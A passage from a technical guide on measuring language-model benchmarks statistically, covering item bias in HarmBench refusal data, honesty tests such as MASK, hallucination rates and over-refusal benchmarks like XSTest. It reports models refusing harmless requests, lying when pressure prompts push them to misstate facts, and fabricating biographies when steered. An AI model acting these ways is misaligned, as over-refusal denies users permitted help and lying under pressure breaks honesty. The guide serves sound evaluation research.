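Newer methods estimate the anchors and the DIF together, but most also assume that DIF is rare or balanced. One chooses the trait shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. When all items have equal discrimination, this treats the item with the median difference as neutral. In Wallin and Huang's example the median is 0, so the method recovers the true shift. If item 3 also had a true difference of 0.6, the median would be 0.6 and the method would fail.

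*DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls it reasonable to assume that relatively few items have DIF. That assumption may hold for a school test, but it may fail for a refusal benchmark if its writers used the field's stock phrases in nearly every item. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction as an unsolved problem and recommend reporting how conclusions change under different plausible assumptions.

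Purification also adds uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the selected anchors can depend on the starting set and on the order in which the procedure adds or removes items. A practical safeguard is to use one set of models to choose the anchors and another to test the items. Zheng and Yang did something similar in their study of model families. They ran three rounds of purification on models from half of the owners (the people or organisations that published them), then used the selected items to score models from the other half.

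### The HarmBench audit

The audit by Stewart and colleagues shows that changing the trait used for matching can make most DIF flags disappear. They used results from 81 models on 398 HarmBench items in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford. The items are 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models judged each response, and it passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

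The researchers first tested whether one trait could explain the results. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and compared their predictions of the hidden responses using log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a statistical model gave to the actual response. The best one-trait model had a log-loss of 0.322, and a model with a separate trait for each of the three item types had 0.258, so the typical probability given to the actual response rose from about 72% to 77%. A model with seven traits, one for each subject area, did only slightly better, at 0.255.

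The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five random splits of the data, so copyright does not account for the whole result.

They then compared the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The table shows how many items each test flagged, depending on the items used for matching.

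| Models matched on | Items tested | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | 398 | 13 | 17 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 2 |
| Contextual requests | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Copyright requests | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The flags may have come from adding different behaviours together. Suppose one developer's models refuse 95% of direct requests and 75% of copyright requests, while another's refuse 75% of direct requests and 95% of copyright requests. If the test has equal numbers of each, all the models score 85%. Among models matched on that total, direct requests look easier for the first developer's models and copyright requests look easier for the second's. Matching on direct requests alone removes the discrepancy, because it gives the first developer's models a higher estimated trait.

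The other reading is that matching within item type hid a real problem. The new trait estimates come from the same items the researchers were testing. If familiar wording makes one developer's models refuse direct requests more often, and does so about equally across most of those items, the advantage becomes part of the estimated trait. This is the 0.8-logit problem on a smaller scale. Stewart and colleagues say their results cannot rule out genuine differences between developers in particular areas. Testing new direct requests in wording that is equally rare in both developers' training data would help decide between the two readings, because an advantage due to familiar wording should shrink on them.

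The flags also didn't disappear as completely as the table suggests, because its counts use a strict cut-off that corrects for testing many items at once. With a 5% cut-off for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 items when matching on the single score and 50 when matching within item type, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

Some of the single-score flags may also reflect poor matching, if they relied on trait estimates from the audit's main one-trait model. That model estimates a discrimination for each item, but the audit's fit statistics imply that it fitted its own training responses worse than a simpler model without discriminations. The simpler model is a special case of the main one, so the software probably failed to find the best fit. Dhar and colleagues had trouble estimating discrimination with the same software and switched to another method. The evidence for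 several traits still holds, because three traits also did better than one in the simpler model (0.263 against 0.330).

Copyright items are a special case because a model can pass them without refusing. It cannot reproduce a song's lyrics if it never memorised them. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this mixture of refusal and memorisation is probably why the copyright trait is so distinct. Text that occurs often in training data is easier to recite, which makes a copyright item harder to pass, while stock wording may make a direct request easier to refuse. These opposite effects of familiarity could cancel out in an average over both kinds of item, even if each were large.

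### Translated benchmarks and language as a stand-in for exposure

Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the quarter of translated items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. In the mathematics benchmark, MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.

An item can keep its rank across languages even when its difficulty changes. The hardest problem in every language keeps its rank even if it becomes far harder in Swahili, so the rule can admit items whose difficulty has shifted. In the study's results on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, science and medical questions kept a more consistent ranking across languages than other subjects did. The DIF test still flagged 45% of the science, technology and mathematics questions, the highest share of any subject, compared with 24% in the humanities.

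The DIF was large as well as common. Among flagged items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. The share of MMLU items flagged in each language was:

| Language | Items flagged |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% |
| French | 22% |
| German | 25% |
| Chinese | 26% |
| Japanese | 27% |
| Swahili | 69% |

Differences between languages may not reflect exposure, even though Swahili has much less text on the web than the other five languages. Dhar and colleagues suggest that translation causes more problems in languages less related to English. The MMLU figures for Chinese and Japanese fit that explanation poorly because they are close to the figure for German. However, six languages are too few to settle the question, and translation quality may also differ among them.

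A bigger obstacle is that using language as the measure of exposure gives every item the same value, and the anchors absorb any effect that all the items share. The overall scarcity of Swahili text therefore cannot explain why one question shifted more than another. To test familiarity, an evaluator would need to count how often each question's terms or facts occur in the Swahili part of the corpus, then check whether questions with rarer terms or facts shifted more. Without those counts, the share of flagged items shows that translated items are not interchangeable, but it does not estimate the effect of exposure.

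### Small groups

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard estimation methods were developed for. A school test may have thousands of pupils and 40 questions. The HarmBench audit had 81 models and 398 items, and its smaller developer group had only 11 models. The usual significance thresholds assume large samples, so they can be wrong for groups this small.

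Simulation can provide a better cut-off. Stewart and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Fit a latent-trait model to the real responses, with the same item parameters for both groups.
2. Use it to generate an artificial table of passes and failures, keeping each model's group label.
3. Run the DIF test on every item in the artificial table and record the largest result.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded results exceed as the cut-off for the real data.

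The artificial data contain no DIF, so they show how large a result chance alone can produce in groups of this size. But they also rely on the fitted model's assumptions. If that model has one trait and the real responses depend on three, the simulated results will vary too little and the cut-off will flag too many items. This may have contributed to the 13 flags under the single score.

An evaluator can also check whether the item estimates depend on a few models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted a latent-trait model to 12 language models, then refitted it 12 times, leaving out a different language model each time. The estimated difficulties stayed stable. Leaving out a whole family of models would be more informative for a study of exposure, since dropping one model changes little if its close relatives remain.

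Some of these problems have no accepted solution. Preston Botter, a co-author of the HarmBench audit, discusses eight open problems in benchmark psychometrics in a 2026 article, *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems*. The audit cites this article on the difficulty of choosing anchors, estimating items separately for each group and calculating uncertainty when the groups are small and the models are related. Stewart and colleagues chose simpler tests because of these difficulties, but acknowledge that the simpler tests have the same problems.

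### Models with shared ancestry

Most statistical tests assume that test-takers are independent. Language models often are not, because developers build many from the same base model or training data. Ten versions of Llama that refuse the same request may provide little more evidence than one.

A standard formula from survey research shows how much this matters:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

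Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between results on an item from models in the same family, after matching on the trait. Suppose the 120 models in the previous section's Mantel-Haenszel example came from 12 families of ten, with each family entirely in one exposure group. If r were 0.5, the 120 models would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. The test statistic would fall from 4.8 to about 0.9, below the threshold of 3.84.

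The remedy is to resample by family. The evaluator randomly draws as many families as the original data contains, with replacement, and recalculates the odds ratio using every model from each family drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval that allows for shared ancestry. This kind of resampling is called a clustered bootstrap. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) proposes one for estimates of benchmark accuracy.

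Resampling becomes unreliable with very few families. One can instead reassign the exposure labels to whole families in every possible way and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. With three families in each group, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 5%. If each group is a single developer, as in the HarmBench comparison, neither method can show whether the result would extend to other developers. Stewart and colleagues note that this dependence may have inflated the number of flags.

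Zheng and Yang had thousands of open models, so they could limit the influence of any one owner. They kept at most five models per owner in each family, then repeated the analysis with limits of one and three, and again without models whose names showed that they were merged, distilled or otherwise derived from others. On four of the five benchmarks, the reversals between closely ranked models remained more common than with random subsets of items. When the owners were split into two halves, 32% to 39% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

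These checks account for shared ownership better than for shared pretraining corpora. If two owners fine-tune the same Llama base model, their models may share a DIF pattern because they share a pretraining corpus. In a study of pretraining frequency, the evaluator should treat all models built on one base as a single family.

### Saturated items and random variation

An item that nearly every model passes provides almost no information about familiarity. An advantage of 0.8 logits raises a 98% pass rate only to 99.1%, or about 0.2 additional passes in a group of 20 models.

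Such items are common in safety tests. Stewart and colleagues wanted to audit four HELM Safety datasets but could use only HarmBench, because average pass rates on the others were between 92% and 94%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a 2026 study of more than 5,000 safety questions and 192 models, predicted model performance using only 1% to 3% of the questions, according to its summary. Most of the remaining questions must have added little, because they either were saturated or duplicated others.

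The evaluator can replace saturated items with harder ones or add weaker models to the pool. Results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, so harder items are usually better. The evaluator should report items that remain saturated as untestable, since a missing flag is not evidence that familiarity has no effect on them.

A model's results also vary randomly between runs. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, a single run records either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 13 points, but the ten runs still count as one test-taker.

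Noise in the matching score can also create false DIF when the groups differ in the trait. Suppose the exposed models are more disposed to refuse. If an exposed model and an unexposed model have the same noisy score, the exposed one probably scored below its usual level and the unexposed one above. The exposed model will then tend to score higher on the next item, which looks like DIF in its favour. Wallin and Huang explain that matching on the total score avoids this problem if all items discriminate equally and none has DIF, but not if discrimination varies. Using more matching items and running each several times reduces the error.

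### Testing hundreds of items

The simulated cut-off in the HarmBench audit limits the chance of even one false flag in a set of tests, which is why it reduced the number of flags under the single score from 94 to 13. The cut-off is appropriate if the evaluator plans to remove flagged items or publish claims about each of them, but it misses many smaller effects.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among the flagged items, for example to 5%, which suits a search for items that deserve a closer reading. Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, in which the evaluator sorts the p-values of the m items from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k / m. With 200 items, the threshold is 0.00025 for the smallest p-value and 0.0025 for the tenth smallest. The evaluator finds the largest k whose p-value is at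 or below its threshold and flags the items with the k smallest p-values.

Neither method accounts for repeating the whole analysis in different ways. Besides the single score, the HarmBench audit used ten narrower scores, each with two group comparisons and two tests, which makes 40 further sets of results. If each set has a 5% chance of containing a false flag, about two sets should contain one by chance. Isolated flags, such as the single contextual item, are therefore weak evidence. The flags on cybercrime items are harder to dismiss because both tests produced them when matching was within that subject.

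A flagged item may also contain a mistake. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab describes research in which up to 84% of the items with unusual statistics had errors, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or grading bugs. The evaluator should rule these out before attributing a flag to familiarity.

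## Honesty: telling a disposition from knowledge of common facts

A language model that gives the wrong date for a treaty may have learned the wrong date, guessed, or learned the right date and given another. Only the last is a lie, but guessing is a different fault, since an honest model would have admitted that it didn't know. Many evaluations score all three the same. Because models learn common facts better than rare ones, that score depends on which facts the evaluation's writers chose.

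An evaluator can avoid this by measuring three attributes separately:

| Attribute | What the model does | Usual effect of rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives correct answers | Lower scores, because the model has learned fewer of the facts |
| Calibrated abstention | Answers when it is probably right and otherwise declines | More occasions to decline, and sometimes more willingness to do so |
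| Sincerity | States what it believes, even under pressure to state something else | Fewer usable tests, because the model often has no belief to contradict |

### Facts seen only once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a pretrained model can be expected to state falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors. Their standard example is a person's birthday, which a model can learn only from text that states it, because nothing about the person's name reveals the date. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

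The proof relies on the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once:

sr = number of facts stated exactly once / total number of statements

Suppose a small corpus states ten birthdays: six times Einstein's, twice Marie Curie's, and once each for two obscure people. Two of the ten statements appear only once, so the singleton rate is 2/10. Under a rule devised by Alan Turing, this rate also estimates the probability that the next birthday belongs to someone not in the corpus. A base model imitates its training text, so it states birthdays for such people about as often as real text would, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Its errors therefore come mainly from facts missing from the corpus, and the singletons indicate how many are missing.

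With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If 20% of 100 million statements are singletons and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18%. With a million statements, this lower bound falls to about 8%.

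The result has limits. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic ones such as sums. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of the earlier bounds becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Greater miscalibration, measured by δ, also loosens the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced models' errors by deliberately making them less calibrated, concentrating probability on facts they had learned well.

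The simplest way for a model to avoid a false answer is to say "I don't know", which alignment training can teach. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach it, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target in the instructions. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and an abstention scores 0. Answering then has an expected score of 0.5 points at 95% confidence and −1 point at 80%.

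The singleton argument predicts where a model will lack the answer, but not whether the model will respond that it doesn't know after alignment training. A test of rare facts gives the model more occasions to guess, so it can produce more wrong answers than a test of common facts even if, on both tests, the model is equally likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

### When the common text is false

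The singleton argument assumes that the training text is true. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests the opposite case with questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions more often. Still larger models later reversed the trend.

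On such questions, familiarity with a topic can lower the score. Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 statements that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and 500 that it doesn't. An evaluator who counts only mentions of the topic would expect a high score, but the model has mostly seen the false claim. Counting true and false statements separately gives a better prediction, at least for a base model. Alignment training reduces such errors, so the prediction may fail for a finished model.

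TruthfulQA is also a poor test of sincerity. A model that repeats a misconception it learned in training is wrong but not lying. Ren and colleagues argue that developers have often mistaken results on truthfulness benchmarks for evidence of honesty, which can make a model appear more honest simply because it has learned more facts.

### How MASK tests for lies

MASK tries to establish what a model believes before deciding whether it has lied. Its 1,500 examples each concern a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

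1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance while drafting a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions approach it indirectly. Consistent answers count as a belief.
3. A language-model judge extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, whether or not the belief is true.

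On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

This procedure stops a false belief from counting as a lie, which removes one effect of familiarity. Another remains, because a model with no consistent belief cannot lie under this definition, and the benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Ignorance therefore raises the score, as two of the 2025 results show:

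| | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Honest statements | 13.9% | 47.6% |
| Lies | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| Neither | 73.0% | 25.8% |
| Honesty score | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| Lies as a share of honest statements and lies | 49% | 36% |

The one-billion-parameter Llama model has the higher honesty score, but it lied more often when it took a clear position on something it had a belief about. The last row isn't a fair measure either, because the "neither" group includes evasive replies as well as cases where the model has no belief, and evading a question is one way to avoid lying.

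Ren and colleagues ran a better check by excluding only the examples on which a model had no belief. In the main results, models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Without the no-belief examples, the negative correlation was weaker, and it disappeared on a stricter measure in which a model fails if it lies at least once in ten runs of the same pressure prompt. Some of the apparent decline in honesty therefore came from larger models having more beliefs to contradict.

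MASK also includes few obscure facts, which limits what it can show about familiarity. Its filter kept prompts that push a model to contradict well-established facts with claims widely recognised as false. This makes it more likely that models have a belief to test.

Adding obscure facts would raise a further problem, because a model may hold beliefs about them less firmly. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, put a statement such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured how far it shifted the model's answers. They averaged over 600 such contexts to calculate an entity's susceptibility:

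susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A) is the uncertainty in the model's answer across all contexts, and H(A | C) is the average uncertainty once the context is known. A susceptibility of zero means the context makes no difference to the answer. In the Pythia model examined most closely, entities that occurred more often in the training data had lower susceptibility.

If the models tested on MASK behave the same way, a pressure prompt about an obscure fact may change what the model believes, and MASK would count the new answer as a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claim new evidence. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. Repeating this check separately for common and rare facts would show whether changed beliefs are a bigger problem for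 rare facts.

Some MASK examples avoid the problem by stating the relevant fact in the prompt, so every model has the same information. An evaluator could extend this method with invented companies and people, although the scenario might still be familiar.

### How models recognise names

Whether a model guesses or abstains depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features that track this recognition. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to look for features that were active almost only for known entities or almost only for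 unknown ones.

Researchers found one feature for known entities and another for unknown entities, and each worked across all four types of entity tested. "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity one.

These features also affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the two-billion-parameter chat model, it declined nearly all questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

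The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they identified also influenced refusal in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining produces the recognition and alignment training links it to refusal. The link could make a model answer too readily when asked about a famous person, since it may recognise the name without having learned the particular fact.

### The Polish entity study

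Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities into known and unknown, which leaves open whether recognition increases gradually with popularity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this with 1,440 names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these four domains has 300 real entities (30 in each tenth of the range of Polish Wikipedia page views) and 60 invented ones. The invented names follow Polish word formation and break into about as many tokens as the real ones.

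Brzezinka asked twelve models from four families questions of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." The families were Bielik, trained mainly for Polish; PLLuM, which consists of other developers' models further pretrained on Polish text; and the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most popular entities from invented ones, using the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. The probe's score for any other name served as a measure of the model's familiarity with it.

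In the largest model of each family, a version of the probe distinguished real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. Some of this may reflect spelling, because a classifier that saw only the letters of the name reached 0.79. The score's correlation with page views among real entities varied much more:

| Model | Polish training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Before further pretraining | 0.10 |
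| PLLuM-12B | After further pretraining | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before further pretraining | 0.19 |
| PLLuM-8B | After further pretraining | 0.36 |
| Bielik-11B | Polish-focused from the start | 0.57 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | Multilingual | 0.11 |

Comparing PLLuM with its source models is most informative, because architecture and size stay constant. The correlation was about 0.17 higher after further pretraining in both comparisons, though PLLuM's developers also did their own instruction tuning, which may have contributed. Size mattered much less in the multilingual models. The correlation was 0.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.11 for one eight times as large. These results cover only four families, so the pattern needs checking in other languages.

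The measure seems to depend more on the name than on the wording of the question. In an earlier set of entities, probes trained on Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of their performance when Brzezinka asked about the same names in English. With names that were not in the probes' training data, Bielik models kept at least 98%, but the two Gemma-4 models kept 74% to 93%.

How often a model abstains depends on more than its familiarity with the subject. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined in 1,600 answers each, even about invented people. Gemma-4-12B declined 44% of questions about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones. But it declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people and only 3% of those about real cities, so many of its refusals seem to be triggered by biographical questions rather than by gaps in its knowledge.

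To test whether familiarity affects refusal, Brzezinka calculated the average difference in Gemma-4-12B's activations between well-known athletes and the rest, then added or subtracted it while the model answered questions about 126 athletes from the earlier set. Adding the difference makes later parts of the model process a name as more familiar, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

| Athletes (42 of each) | Refused without intervention | Refused when made more familiar | Refused when made less familiar |
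|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

Across the obscure and invented athletes combined, refusal fell from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and usually turned the output into nonsense, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

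This is strong evidence that something close to familiarity can control whether this model abstains. It is weaker evidence that the model normally decides this way, because Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test and applied it throughout the answer, not just while the model read the question. The direction may also reflect other differences between the groups, such as how natural the names look.

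### How a judge hid the effect of popularity

Brzezinka also collected five answers about each of 240 real entities from the largest model in each family, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether they were correct. For Bielik-11B, the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least popular tenth of entities to 68% for the most popular tenth. For Gemma-4-12B, the share hardly changed, which looks like evidence that Gemma's reliability does not depend on popularity.

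In fact, the judge had marked many of Gemma's refusals as correct. The paper puts the share at about 88%, while counts in one of its footnotes (327 of 543) give 60%. Even the lower figure is enough to hide a large effect, as this invented example shows:

| | Obscure entities | Popular entities |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 50 | 20 |
| Answered correctly | 0 | 20 |
| Answered wrongly | 50 | 60 |
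| Marked correct if the judge accepts 60% of refusals | 30 | 32 |
| Correct among answered questions | 0% | 25% |

The judged scores are almost identical, although the model never answered correctly about an obscure entity. The last row matches Gemma's actual results. After Brzezinka removed Gemma's refusals, its accuracy was 0% on the least popular tenth of entities and 25% on the most popular tenth, and the overall share of entities it got wrong rose from 60% to 90%.

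Given the same instructions, a second judge, GPT-5.2, accepted refusals far less often. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by having the judge label each answer correct, incorrect or declined. When Brzezinka did this, the judge's refusal labels matched a keyword search on 99% of answers. Declining may well be the honest response, but it should raise the abstention score and not change the accuracy score.

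### Two models with identical dispositions

Even with separate labels, an evaluator can mistake a difference in knowledge for a difference in honesty. Suppose two models each guess on 70% of the common questions they cannot answer and 30% of the rare ones, perhaps because they recognise the names in the common questions. Model A knows most common facts, so only 10% of the questions it cannot answer are common, compared with 50% for model B. Model A therefore guesses on 34% of all the questions it cannot answer and model B on 50%, even though both guess at the same rate within each group.

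| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common questions, per 100 it cannot answer | 10 | 50 |
| Rare questions, per 100 it cannot answer | 90 | 50 |
| Guesses on common questions (70%) | 7 | 35 |
| Guesses on rare questions (30%) | 27 | 15 |
| Overall guess rate | 34% | 50% |

The two models would behave identically on any question that neither could answer. Model A appears considerably more honest, by 16 points, entirely because of the mix of questions. If both models guessed more on rare questions than on common ones, model A would appear less honest instead.

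### Reading the AA-Omniscience results

The same problem affects AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

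The formula excludes correct answers, so each model's rate is calculated over a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79%, on the late-2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its rate was therefore about 57% of the questions it did not get right, but because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

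Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates on that leaderboard, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was next at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as lowest at 1%. Small models usually know far fewer facts, so their rates are probably calculated over most of the test, including its easier questions, while Fable 5.2's rate is calculated over only the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly.

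The mix of questions probably cannot explain the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and the Gemini models. Suppose Fable 5.2 misses 21 of 100 questions and a Gemini model misses those 21 too. With a rate of 4%, the Gemini model answers at most about 4 of the 100 incorrectly, however little it knows. Even if all 4 were among those 21, its rate on them would be only 19%. The Gemini model may not miss all 21, but that assumption would have to be badly wrong for the mix of questions to explain the whole gap.

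A similar calculation helps when comparing a new model with its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, and that accuracy rose modestly. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. The old model then missed 50 of every 100 questions and gave wrong answers to 46 of those. If the new model's 45 misses were all among those 50, the old model would have given wrong answers to at least 41 of the 45 (91%). The fall to 51% therefore reflects a real change in how the model responds when it lacks the right answer.

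Smaller gaps are harder to interpret unless the models know about the same amount. In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained much more often. These comparisons are better evidence about disposition than the raw leaderboard, although two models with the same accuracy can know different facts.

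The hallucination rate also combines guesses with sincere mistakes. A model that confidently repeats a wrong date it learned from an unreliable web page gets the same mark as one that picked a date at random. A cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered, which makes it look less knowledgeable than it is. GPT-5 helped to write and revise the questions, so they may be more familiar to some models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour models from the same family.

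Version 1.1 removed saturated questions, which lowered most models' net scores. The removal would not change the hallucination rate of a model that had answered all of those questions correctly, because the rate's denominator excludes correct answers. It could change the rate of a weaker model that had missed some of them, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

### Matching models on what they know

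A fairer comparison first establishes what each model knows, then compares the models on facts for which their knowledge is the same. The evaluator can do this in five steps:

1. Collect several thousand facts and sort them into familiarity strata by how many training documents mention both the entity and the answer. For closed models, an indirect measure of popularity has to serve. Add questions about invented entities as a control.
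2. Tell each model to give its best answer even if unsure, and ask each question five times in different words. An item is known if at least four answers are correct, a false belief if at least four give the same wrong answer, and unknown if the answers vary. Set aside items that fit none of these descriptions.
3. To test abstention, select items that are unknown to both models. In new conversations, ask the questions again with permission to decline.
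4. To test sincerity, select items that both models know. Apply pressure prompts with the same stakes in every stratum, and check afterwards whether the belief has changed.
5. Compare the models within each stratum before calculating any overall figure.

In the example of models A and B, step 5 would give both models 70% on common questions and 30% on rare ones, so the false difference in honesty would disappear. If model A instead guessed on 40% of the shared common questions and model B on 70%, the gap would be evidence of different dispositions. McNemar's test suits each stratum because both models answer the same items.

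Step 2 requires an answer to every question because a cautious model would otherwise decline some questions it could answer. Steps 3 and 4 use new conversations so that the model's earlier answers don't influence later ones. Page views alone would be a poor basis for matching, because in the Polish study the familiarity probe still helped predict the errors of Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka adjusted for page views and domain.

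Matching requires a large pool of questions. Estimating a guess rate of about 50% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 96 questions whose answers the model doesn't know. If a strong model knows 95% of common facts, the evaluator needs about 1,900 common questions to find 96 it doesn't know, and still more to find 96 that neither model knows.

The items that survive may also be unusual. If two strong models both lack a widely reported fact, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong, so someone should read these items before using them. The evaluator can find more facts the models don't know by asking obscure questions about famous people, such as the name of a film star's first landlord. Comparing these with equally obscure questions about little-known people would show whether a familiar name makes a model guess when it lacks the fact. The evaluator needs a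 reliable record of the true answers to distinguish a guess from knowledge.

When testing sincerity, two models may both know a fact but differ in how firmly they believe it. The evaluator can measure this by putting a plain false statement before the question, as Du and colleagues did, and checking how often the answer changes. If the evaluator selects common and rare facts for which such statements change the answer equally often, a higher rate of apparent lying on rare facts is less likely to be due to weaker beliefs.

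## Refusal: telling a judgment of harm from a reaction to words

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. A model that reacts to alarming words without judging the request can also do well, because many harmful requests contain such words. To test whether a model recognises harm, an evaluator therefore has to include harmless requests in similar language and report the refusal rate for each type of request.

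### Two benchmarks that include harmless requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech, and others ask about violence in a video game. It also has 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model will refuse both requests if it reacts to the word "kill", but only the second if it judges what is being asked.

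In 2023, two models that refused nearly all of the test's harmful questions differed widely on its harmless ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 99.5% of the harmful questions and 38% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 refused 97.5% of the harmful questions and 6.4% of the harmless ones.

XSTest is now too easy for many models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of only 0.4% to 2.8% on it. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had already built a larger and harder set. They had a language model write harmful requests and reword them into harmless ones, then kept the 80,000 that at least two of three other models judged safe. A subset called Hard-1K contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models of the time refused,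 and a separate set contains 600 harmful prompts.

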